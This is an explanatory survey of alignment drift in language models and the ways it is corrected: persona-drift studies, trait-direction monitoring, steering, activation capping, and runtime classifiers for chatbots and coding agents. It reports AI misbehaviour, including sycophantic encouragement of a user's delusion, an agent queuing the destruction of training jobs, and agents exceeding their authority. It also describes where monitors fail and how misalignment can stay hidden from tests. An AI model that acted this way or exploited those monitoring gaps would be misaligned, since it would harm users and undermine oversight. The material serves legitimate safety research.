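A user who notices that a chatbot has drifted can correct it, but the bad replies stay in the conversation. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, argues that these replies continue to influence later ones, so drift can slow down but can't reverse until the user clears or ends the conversation. Yao offers no measurements, and the conclusion doesn't follow from the argument, because a newer correction may influence the model more than the old replies do.

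In *Drift No More?*, drift levelled off. Three open models rewrote a passage while receiving requests that conflicted with their instructions, or played customers with a fixed goal, in conversations of about ten turns or fewer. In the customer conversations, two reminders of the goal brought the models' word probabilities 6–12% closer to those of GPT-4.1. The paper describes drift by the equation

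change in D by the next turn = a + b × D

where D is the distance from GPT-4.1. If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, and it settles around −a/b. For the smallest Llama model, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives 20.4.

A negative b, which the paper interprets as a force pulling the model back towards its goal, would also appear if there were no such force. When a number varies randomly around a fixed average, an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one, and b comes out at about −1. Without reminders, the estimates ranged from −0.96 to −1.43. The results therefore show that drift didn't build up over a few turns, but they are weak evidence of a restoring force. For one model, the estimated resting level was even slightly higher with reminders than without.

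Longer conversations gave a different result. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with ADHD. Four judge models rated the symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling when the conversations ended.

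Every kind of reminder slowed this decline, but none stopped it. A two-sentence reminder of the role slowed it by 22–27%, and repeating the full description of the student slowed it by 35–38%. An instruction about the behaviours that had drifted slowed it by 87%. Sending reminders when a detector found drift worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule. Monitoring was useful mainly for deciding what to put in the reminder.

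These conversations also contain evidence against Yao. When Leins and colleagues reinserted the full description on a fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points over the intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.2 over those without one. The second figure includes the decline before the first reminder, which makes the contrast look larger. Still, drift briefly reversed while all the earlier text was in the conversation. It then resumed, perhaps because they removed each reminder after one reply.

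A model that stops playing a student with ADHD may simply be returning to its usual manner. A deployed assistant is usually meant to have that manner, so these results may overstate how much it would drift. *ContextEcho* is closer to real use because it relies on transcripts of 57 actual work sessions, mostly in software engineering. The models' manner had already changed at the first measurement, and the change shrank slightly as the sessions went on. Inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens returned nearly all the tested models to their usual manner without removing the conversation history, and the correction did not detectably fade over the stretches tested.

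This is further evidence that drift can reverse, though the test was easy because the model was told in the inserted exchange that it had no aesthetic preferences, and the questions that followed included one about its favourite programming language. The amount of drift is also uncertain, because five judge models gave conflicting results even for its average direction.

Yao's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, but none of these studies followed a real person's conversations over months, which is the situation Yao describes. Clearing a conversation also resets only the model. It doesn't undo what a drifted chatbot has already persuaded the user to do, such as quit a job.

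### Correcting only what detectors find

Repeated correction may also leave behind the kinds of drift that are hardest to detect. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine this possibility as the "Alignment Drift Hypothesis", which holds that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed, imperfect tests.

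Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents with long-term memories. Each month, 2% of the well-behaved agents drift. The company's tests catch 90% of those that drift, and the company corrects them. In the first month, the tests catch 18 and miss two. If the missed agents are never found, about 24 will have drifted unnoticed after a year and 113 after five years. By then the tests will catch only 16 a month, which could look like an improvement.

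The calculation depends on agents keeping their memories. If the company restarts every agent from the approved version each month, it will never have more than about two undetected cases at a time. This works only if the approved version is sound and the company can do without what the agents have learned.

Clymer and colleagues built two simple models. The first simulated 10,000 agents that differed in how quickly they drifted and how easy their drift was to detect. Misalignment grew more slowly over time because correction removed the agents that drifted fastest. The share of aligned agents fell only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it fell about as much in the first 100 rounds as in the next 9,900. Misalignment built up faster when fewer of the starting agents were slow to drift.

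The second model represented an AI system by four numbers, including the bias of the detector that developers trained it against. Each correction improved the system's behaviour but made the detector a little less reliable, until serious misalignment could go unnoticed. Clymer and colleagues then added a penalty for distorting the detector, reasoning that this might also damage abilities the system needs, and alignment no longer collapsed.

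Clymer and colleagues also give a good objection to their own hypothesis. Random changes may well move a system away from alignment, since only a few of its possible states are aligned. But states in which a system is secretly misaligned and still passes every test are also unusual, so random changes should move it out of those too. Drift would favour hidden misalignment only if there were many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned. They know of no test of this.

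Their own experiment was inconclusive. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model drifted very little under repeated fine-tuning, while misalignment in GPT-4o-mini rose and then fell. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current agents but might be true for more capable ones.

There is much better evidence for the weaker claim that correction often removes only the faults that tests reveal. OpenAI's rollback restored a sycophantic model that had passed its tests. One of Kaplan's models could have passed with reasoning on while giving far worse answers with reasoning off. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the repaired models showed almost no faults until the prompts resembled code.

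Developers can check whether a correction works beyond the tests that guided it by setting other tests aside and never using them to choose training data or decide which version to release. If misbehaviour falls on the tests that guided the correction but stays the same on those set aside, the correction has fixed only what the guiding tests could detect. A test stops being useful for this check once developers train or select models to pass it.

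## Reading and steering the model's internal state

Most tests for drift judge a model by what it writes. Developers who have the model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes before it writes anything. These numbers can shift while the answers stay the same, as they did in Kaplan's reasoning model. Developers can also change the numbers directly to correct the model's behaviour.

### From activations to a trait direction

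A language model processes text in a series of layers. For every token, each layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use to predict the next token. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, each of the 28 layers produces 3,584 activations per token. Activations vary with the text, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

A trait such as sycophancy rarely corresponds to a single one of these numbers. But if a model behaves sycophantically in one set of cases and honestly in another, the average activations of the two sets differ, and that difference gives a trait direction. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, compute it as follows:

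1. Write five system prompts that ask for the trait and five that ask for its opposite. For harmlessness, one prompt describes a safe, responsible AI and another says that the model has no safety constraints.
2. Combine each prompt with the same 30 questions, which gives 150 cases on each side.
3. Record the activations at one chosen layer, just before the model starts its reply.
4. Average the activations on each side, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1.

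In symbols,

d = (h₊ − h₋) / ‖h₊ − h₋‖

where h₊ and h₋ are the average activations with and without the trait. To read the trait in a new case, the developer multiplies each activation by the matching number in d and adds up the results. This sum is the projection.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, averaging (1, 2) without the trait and (4, 6) with it. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by the length gives d = (0.6, 0.8). The two averages have projections of 2.2 and 7.2. A new case with activations (2, 5) has a projection of 5.2, which is 60% of the way from 2.2 to 7.2.

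In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. The traits they studied were evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). Their method averages activations over the model's replies instead of reading them before each reply begins. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what counts as an individual in a language model, these vectors predicted and controlled the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces.

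### Monitoring seven traits during fine-tuning

Nghiem and colleagues tested how well such readings reveal emergent misalignment during training. They used directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations, and measured how far the average had moved along each direction since training began. They then trained a predictor to estimate the model's rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. The monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

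The monitor was built on four kinds of training data: insecure code, harmful medical advice, ordinary mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture in which the model sometimes complied with harmful requests. It was tested on three others: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. The test covered 468 saved versions of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of these versions, 217 gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time.

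| What the monitor used | Dangerous versions missed | Safe versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector, for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The persona vector caught nearly all the dangerous versions but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous versions, so the choice of traits mattered.

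Nghiem and colleagues also tested whether the monitor was simply detecting that a model had changed. They trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same questions. In Llama, the safe training moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did. Even so, across all four models the monitor flagged only 0.9% of the safe versions and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones.

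In 16 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the internal alarm came at the same check at which the model's answers crossed the 6% line. It came earlier in four runs and later in four. The average lead was less than one training step, though for Llama on financial advice it was ten. The monitor's main advantage is that a check doesn't require the model to write replies or a judge to grade them, so a developer can run it often and save the behavioural tests for versions that trigger an alarm.

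These results depend heavily on how closely a new case resembles the ones used to build the monitor. When training changed all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added ones, the monitor missed more than a fifth of the dangerous versions. It missed every dangerous version of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and still missed 16.4% after Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt it with data from that model. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. A developer therefore needs a starting model that isn't already misaligned and some examples of harmful training.

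Kaplan took the same seven readings with Nghiem and colleagues' published code, but without their predictor, and found them much harder to interpret. In Qwen, training on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading about two-thirds as far as training on harmful advice did, although the correct advice didn't make the model's answers any more self-interested. Two training runs on the same data could differ by about 20% of the full shift. A single trait reading can therefore show that a model has changed without showing that the change is harmful. The predictor probably did better because it combined all seven readings and had learned from both harmful and harmless training. Without such a predictor, a developer can compare the readings with those from a similar fine-tune on harmless data.

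### Steering during fine-tuning or after it

Steering means adding a multiple of a trait direction to the activations as the model runs:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the direction for the trait and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait. In late steering, the developer fine-tunes the model, then subtracts the unwanted trait's direction whenever the model generates text. In early steering, which researchers call preventative steering, the developer adds that direction during fine-tuning and stops when the model is deployed.

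Adding a bad trait to a model's activations during training can keep the model from learning that trait. *Where is the Mind?* points out that fine-tuning can itself work by adding a constant vector to the activations. If a set of training examples would push a model five units towards hallucination, and the developer adds those five units to the activations at every training step, the model can fit the examples without building the push into its weights. Once the developer stops adding them, the model should be roughly as truthful as it was before training.

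*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025) compared the two approaches on a common task, teaching a model new facts. This can increase hallucination because the model learns to state things it previously had no basis for. Chen and Arditi trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each reworded as 20 short conversations. They then steered just strongly enough to bring hallucination back to its original level.

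| Version | New facts answered correctly | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% | starting level |
| Fine-tuned, then steered late | 37% | substantially lower |
| Fine-tuned with early steering | 79% | preserved |

Without steering, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts by 87 percentage points, to 93%. Late steering reduced that gain by 56 points, and early steering reduced it by 14.

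This is direct evidence that preventing a fault during training can have fewer side effects than suppressing it later. However, it comes from one small model and one trait, and the late correction applied constant steering to a model whose weights still contained the fault. Chen and Arditi did not compare early steering with rollback or further training. The experiment tested only one offline method, early steering, against one online method, late steering, so it doesn't show that offline intervention is generally better than online correction.

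Steering during training requires the developer to guess which trait the training data will encourage. A wrong guess seems to do little damage to the model's general knowledge. When Chen and Arditi steered against evil, sycophancy and hallucination while training on harmless medical data, MMLU scores barely changed.

But MMLU can miss other side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested early steering on three open models fine-tuned on data designed to encourage sycophancy or hallucination. As steering strength increased, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points, but how often the models answered harmful requests changed much more. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests in one benchmark from 72.3% to 4.4%. Much of this improvement may have come from undoing damage, because fine-tuning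 on the hallucination data seemed to have weakened the model's refusals.

The safety tests gave conflicting results for sycophancy. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% in one test, while the score for harmful answers in another fell from 67% to 61%. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

Early steering also suppressed the traits less completely in Tang and colleagues' experiment than in Chen and Arditi's. Even with the strongest steering, hallucination scores stayed between 70% and 95%, and sycophancy scores between 28% and 76%. This may be because Tang and colleagues steered at a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at all of them. Tang and colleagues' results can't show whether early or late steering is better, because they applied late steering only to the original models, which had never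 been trained on the bad data.

Late steering can also have hidden side effects. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering typically changed scores on two knowledge tests by less than 5%, but it made jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) succeed more often. A developer who steers a model should therefore repeat its safety tests as well as its ability tests.

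Inoculation prompting is a simpler way to prevent a trait during training. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction, and then leaves the instruction out at deployment. In *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, Samyani (2026) found that early steering suppressed sycophancy better on a mathematics task. Giving the model the instruction again also usually brought back less of the unwanted behaviour after steering than after inoculation. Both methods eliminated emergent misalignment in two other tests, but this is weak evidence because, as a commenter pointed out, the untreated models were misaligned in only 1.4% and 2.6% of replies, and the test had just eight questions.

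### Activation capping

Constant steering changes the model's activations during every reply, including good ones, whereas activation capping changes them only when they leave a normal range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) designed activation capping in *The Assistant Axis* for chatbots that slip out of their usual role as helpful assistants.

Three open models answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard, and then as themselves. The average activations for the models' normal replies, minus the average for replies fully in another role, gave a direction called the Assistant Axis. A high projection onto this axis means the model is close to its usual manner.

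In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing. They moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. The latest user message was a good predictor of where the next reply would fall. This counts against Yao's view that drift can't reverse until the user clears the conversation, though each message also depends on what came before it. In one example, a model playing a criminal returned to its normal range after a series of practical questions, then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

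Moving away from the assistant end is a risk factor for harm, but it may be harmless. A model's position correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with its rate of harmful answers on the next turn. Models playing an angel were about as far from the assistant end as models playing a demon, but they gave fewer harmful answers.

For each token, capping works as follows:

1. Compute the projection of the activations onto the Assistant Axis, h · v, where v has length 1.
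2. If the projection is at or above a minimum τ, change nothing.
3. If it is below τ, add just enough of v to bring it up to τ.

In symbols,

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

With τ at 10, the method leaves a projection of 12 unchanged and raises a projection of 7 to 10 by adding three units of v. Lu and colleagues apply the cap at several layers at once, using layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They set τ at the 25th percentile of projections from their role-playing and normal replies, which is close to the average for a normal reply. The cap probably also acts on many ordinary tokens, though usually by a small amount.

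Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to play a harmful character. It caused no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without a cap, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, and a 60% cut from 80% would still leave 32%. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the value of τ using these same tests, so the method may do somewhat worse on new ones.

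The evidence on ordinary drift is much thinner, consisting of a few example conversations. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously and didn't encourage the delusion. As with other replays, it is unknown how the user would have reacted to the better replies.

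A cap set in one language may not suit another. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured Qwen 3 32B's normal state in 31 languages. Only English was above the cap set with English data. In the other 30, the cap would change activations even when the model was behaving normally, and the change would be largest in languages with little text on the web.

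Yoo and colleagues did not test how this would affect the quality of replies, but a similar problem has worsened a model's performance in English. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that steers Llama 3.3 70B whenever its activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary for honesty. Activations for neutral text also fell on the wrong side, so the method kept correcting harmless replies, and MMLU accuracy dropped by 16 points. The same method did little damage when it steered for compassion instead.

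A developer whose service runs in several languages should at least set τ separately for each. The direction seems to carry over between languages better than τ does. Across nine languages, strong constant steering towards the assistant end cut harmful answers to a jailbreak from 51% to 23%, and the English direction worked about as well as each language's own.

### Access to the weights and choice of traits

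All of these methods require access to the model's activations, which API customers don't have. These customers can still try inserting text, such as the short exchange that returned nearly all the models in *ContextEcho* to their usual manner. Providers of closed models could use capping, but Lu and colleagues tested it only on two open models, neither at the frontier, and with Qwen's reasoning switched off.

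Trait directions can remain useful through a lot of further training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), directions computed early in a model's first stage of training could still steer the finished chatbot. But in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that a direction that controlled cognitive biases in an ordinary chat model did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained to reason. Developers should therefore recheck their directions after a major update.

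A developer also has to decide in advance which traits to look for. Nobody at OpenAI would have thought to compute a direction for goblins before users complained about GPT-5.1. The Assistant Axis is broader, but a chatbot can flatter its users while still acting as an assistant, so capping activations along it might not have stopped GPT-4o's sycophancy. For some traits, the usual contrasting prompts don't produce a usable direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that researchers can sometimes take the direction from a related fine-tuned version of the model instead.

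## Correcting a system while it acts

Activation capping corrects a model at each token it writes, without waiting for an engineer to notice a problem. Other online corrections repeat the same loop, though they may track a robot's hand or an agent's next command instead of activations:

1. Observe what the system is doing or is about to do.
2. Estimate how far this departs from the intended behaviour.
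3. Choose a response, such as allowing the action, changing it, blocking it or asking a person.
4. Apply the response before the system's next step, then start again.

### The timing condition

The loop prevents harm only if

time to detect the deviation + time to correct it < time until the action does harm

A harmful email does its damage almost as soon as an agent sends it, so a check that starts afterwards is too late. Developers can make the agent wait for the check before sending anything. The check then always finishes in time, but every email goes out a little later. There is more time to check text while the model is writing it. If a dangerous recipe takes 400 tokens to explain and the model writes 50 tokens a second, the check has up to eight seconds before the user has the whole recipe.

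A check can run alongside a model with almost no delay. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) describes a small classifier that looks for useless repetition in a model's reasoning. The classifier runs while the model computes its next token, and it finishes first. Making the model wait for the classifier's result slows it by at most about 0.4%.

A system that corrects mistakes in time during testing may fail to do so when busy. *DIALER* (2026) corrects the mistakes of a video-recognition model on rarely seen objects, with a deadline of one second per result. With up to eight video streams, at most 1.0% of results came late, but with twelve, 10.7% did. The system also drops optional correction work when time runs short, so an overloaded service can deliver results on time but uncorrected. Developers should therefore measure delays at peak load.

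### Drift2Act

Most drift detectors only raise an alarm. Drift2Act, which Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) present in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, also chooses what to do next. They built it for conventional classifiers whose incoming data change, so the drift it handles is mostly covariate or concept drift and not policy drift. For each new input, it works as follows:

1. Compare the last 256 inputs with a reference set of 2,048. The monitors measure whether the inputs look different to the model, whether the model has become less confident, and, once some correct labels arrive, whether its confidence still matches its accuracy.
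2. Turn this evidence into probabilities for four situations: no drift, covariate drift, concept drift, or drift in one subgroup.
3. Request the correct labels for a random sample of recent inputs, and use them to compute an upper bound on the error rate.
4. If the bound is 20% or lower, pick a cheap response: do nothing, recalibrate, request more labels, or adapt the model with a few training steps on recent unlabelled inputs.
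5. If the bound is above 20%, abstain and pass inputs to a fallback such as a human reviewer. Then schedule a rollback or, if the last rollback was too recent, retraining.

Of these responses, only abstaining is an online correction, because it stops the current prediction.

Each response carries a penalty, ranging from 0.2 units for recalibrating to 12 for retraining, with abstaining at 0.3 and a rollback at 1.5. The controller can request at most 3,000 labels per stream of data. It must also wait 400 steps between rollbacks and 800 between retrainings, which keeps it from making drastic changes in quick succession.

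To choose among the responses that use few resources, the controller consults a table of how much each one should help with each kind of drift. Suppose it puts the probability of covariate drift at 70%, concept drift at 20% and no drift at 10%. The table lists adaptation's gains in these cases as 0.70, 0.30 and 0.05, where a gain of 1 means a fall of 10 percentage points in the error rate. The expected gain from adaptation is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.56. The same calculation for recalibration gives about 0.30. If each unit of resources used cancels 0.1 of gain, adaptation scores 0.46 and recalibration 0.28, so the controller chooses adaptation.

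Lamaakal and colleagues estimated these gains offline, from 200 simulated episodes of drift per dataset, and then fixed them. The controller therefore reacts online but does not learn from the results of its responses. If adaptation makes a real case worse, it will still be the table's recommended response the next time.

The upper bound on the error rate is

U = error rate in the sample + √( ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n )

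where n is the number of labels and δ, set at 5%, is the highest acceptable probability that the bound ever fails. As in the betting test for behavioural shifts, the guarantee covers every look at the data, so the controller can ask for more labels because the first ones looked bad without invalidating the bound. The full method also divides δ among time steps, which makes the bound wider still.

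Lamaakal and colleagues tested Drift2Act on two collections of real images and one artificial stream. These are the results for medical images from a series of hospitals.

| Method | Total cost | Steps above the error limit | Steps to recover | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 | 5% |
| Adapt at every step | 58.0 | 3 | 74 | 82% |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 | 21% |
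| Drift2Act without the bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 | 16% |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 | 10% |

The last column gives the share of steps at which a method intervened when the error rate was already acceptable. Drift2Act is the safest method on these figures and uses less than half the resources of constant adaptation.

But the figures contradict the paper's definitions. Recovery time is the number of steps after the onset of drift before the error rate returns to 20% or below, and the third column is meant to count every step above 20%. A system that took 62 steps to recover must have spent about 62 steps above 20%, but the column reports zero.

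The bound doesn't fit the results either. The controller samples at most 64 labels at a time, and with n = 64 the square root is about 0.30, so even a sample with no errors would give a bound of about 30%. A controller that followed the published rules would therefore always abstain. A bound below 20% requires at least 173 labels with no errors. Drift2Act is useful as a design, but these experiments can't show how well it works.

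A valid bound can also be slow to reflect a change. Labels arrive 50 steps late, and the bound covers the average error over a window of 1,024 inputs. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 40%, that average passes 20% only after about 490 steps. The faster monitors in the first step may detect the change sooner, but they don't provide the same guarantee.

### RoboThink

*RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) pairs a fast robot policy with a slower AI agent that monitors it. The policy turns camera images and an instruction into short bursts of movement. The agent, by default Claude Opus 5.5, identifies what is going wrong and sends the policy instructions to compensate.

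Here the robot's actuation or surroundings drift, not its policy. In the main experiments, the researchers add an unknown offset to every motion command, as a badly calibrated motor might. The policy still plans the same movements, but the hand ends up somewhere else. The results are therefore evidence about online correction in general, but they don't show that an agent can repair a policy that has itself changed.

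The agent steps in after each of the first three bursts and then after every fourth. It receives recent images, the user's request, and a table of commanded and actual movements. In one run, the policy commanded a movement of 8.5 cm to the left and the hand moved 9.8 cm. The agent estimates the offset from such gaps, and software turns the estimate into a short text, such as an instruction to push back to the right. The policy follows this text until the agent steps in again.

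Just adding the text to the policy's prompt cut success under a random offset from 42% to 16%, because the policy had never learned what such feedback meant. Zhang and colleagues taught it using a version of DAgger in which the agent is the expert. The robot acts under an offset, and they subtract the agent's estimate of that offset from each planned movement, then train the policy on the corrected plans. They also paired the same situation with different feedback and corrections, so that the policy could not succeed by ignoring the text.

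The table shows success rates on simulated household tasks.

| Situation | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 9% | 87% |
| Random offset, fixed during each run | 42% | 84% |
| No offset | 96% | 89% |
| Offset reverses during the run | 9% | 71% |
| Robot mishears the task | 0% | 96% |
| User changes the task midway | 7% | 91% |
| Random offset, and the scene changes midway | 4% | 20% |

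When the task itself was wrong, a new instruction wasn't enough, because the policy could not continue from the middle of a different task. The robot first retraced its movements with its gripper open, then started the right task. This works only if the movements can be retraced, so it would not help a robot that had already poured the milk.

The last row covers events such as a moved target or a new obstacle. The agent could still correct the offset, but it can't add a skill that the policy lacks, and four in five attempts failed.

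When there was no offset, the agent sometimes falsely reported one, and success fell by 7 percentage points. That drop is only three of 45 runs, and two repeats of the training gave success rates of 93% and 84%, so its true size is uncertain. Success did not fall on a two-armed robot, where the original policy controlled the robot whenever no feedback was active. This is a sensible precaution for any correction that involves retraining the system.

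The robot held still during each call to the agent, which took a median of 8.2 seconds. A successful run took a median of 55 seconds, compared with 11 for the policy alone and more than two minutes when an agent controlled the robot by itself. The robot meets the timing condition only because its surroundings don't change while it waits. Holding still is safe for an arm above a table but not for a car on a motorway.

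Zhang and colleagues also let the policy try alone first and called the agent only if that try failed. After the second try, success was 84% with either kind of offset and 97% with no offset. This was about as good as correcting the robot throughout, and it avoided most of the harm from false alarms. Under the constant offset, success reached only 7% when the policy tried again without the agent, so the agent's advice still mattered.

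However, the simulator put every object back in its starting place before the second try. A real robot that has dropped a bottle may not be able to start again from the same position. When an operator can easily reset the scene, it is simpler to wait for a failure and then correct it. The reason to act earlier is that some actions can't be undone.

### Checks on text as a model writes it

A check on a language model's output can block the rest of a reply, discard a draft and request another, make the model decline to answer, or refer the case to a person. *Exstill* (2026) describes how OpenAI screens replies from GPT-5's reasoning models for help with biological weapons. A fast classifier picks out conversations about the subject, and a second model then determines whether the user may see the reply.

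Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on wrongful refusals and cost. The system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as follows:

1. A probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations at each token, much like a projection onto a trait direction.
2. A running average smooths these scores, so that one odd token doesn't stop a harmless reply.
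3. If the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the reply together with the user's question. This happens for about 5.5% of traffic.
4. The system combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe, and refuses if the total is too high.

The question matters because users can ask for harmful information in code words. A reply about "food flavourings" looks harmless unless the classifier also processes the earlier message that used the term to mean a reagent.

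Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect the replies. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Some of those refusals would have been right, so the rate of wrongful refusals is at most 0.05%. On a service with 100,000 requests an hour, that is at most 50 wrongful refusals an hour.

The first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs, and the new one adds about 1%, according to the company's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. The fall in refusals is harder to judge. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, but that was only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues found that a system of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries, not far above the new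 system's 0.05%.

As with drift, a low overall rate of false alarms can hide a serious problem for one group of users, such as biologists. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, though it still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

### Checks on an agent's actions

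Agents need a check before each risky action, because an action can do its harm at once. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how its coding agent does this:

- The agent can read files and edit those in its own project without a check, because version control makes such edits easy to review.
- For other actions, a fast classifier answers yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
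- If it says to block, the same model reasons about the action before making a final decision.
- After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, bring in a person.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad action, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

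The fast stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of dangerous actions, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that its engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the change's history.

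Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocks may be mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 checked actions include 100 dangerous ones. The check blocks about 83 of those and about 400 harmless ones. This is tolerable because the agent can usually just try again after a false block. If every block ended the session, a session with 500 harmless actions would have an 87% chance of ending on a false alarm.

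The check also has to be better than the person it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent and were asked, partway through, to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused, whereas the classifier blocked the same commands 89% of the time. People refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

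The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, so the experiment may understate how careful people usually are. But real users approve 97% of such requests, which also suggests that few read them closely. Asking a person for approval is therefore a weak safeguard when the requests are frequent. People may pay more attention to rare requests, but the experiment didn't test this.

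In one case inside Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes in about 2,000 running containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

These checks can require a lot of computation. OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model outside the company for signs of misalignment, and according to *Exstill*, it notes that this takes significant computing power.

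### Deviations nobody specified

An online check has to recognise a fault the first time it occurs, and it can usually recognise only faults that someone has already described. Classifiers that detect help with weapons would not flag GPT-4o's praise for the soggy cereal cafe.

RoboThink's agent had a similar limitation. Its prompt included a warning that a constant bias might affect the motion commands. When the bias reversed midway, the agent detected the change one call late, and the robot succeeded in 51% of runs. Adding a sentence to the prompt about the bias possibly changing raised this to 71%. But the agent also helped with a fault that the feedback training had never included, a downward pull on the hand whenever it held an object, raising success from 41% to 59%.

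BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority. Some of these actions, such as edits to project files, skip its classifier, but the classifier still missed 70% of those it examined. Another Claude model graded the results, with human verification, and the tasks were much vaguer than typical ones. The results show how much Anthropic's 17% figure depends on the cases tested, but they don't replace it.

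One remedy is to forbid whatever the user hasn't authorised, as auto mode's instructions do. Developers then don't have to list every possible bad action, but the misses show that judging consent is hard too. Another remedy is to grade a random sample of outputs, as Drift2Act does. This can reveal a rise in errors whatever the cause, provided the graders recognise them.

### Corrections that hide the drift

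A correction that works can make the underlying fault harder to measure. If the share of a model's drafts that are bad rises from 0.4% to 2%, and a check stops 90% of the bad ones, the share of bad replies that reach users rises from about 0.04% to 0.2%. With one false alarm allowed per million graded responses, CUSUM needs about 850 graded responses to detect the change in drafts, but about 8,500 to detect it in delivered replies. The developer may not notice that the service now depends on the check, and a later change to the check could let the full 2% reach users.

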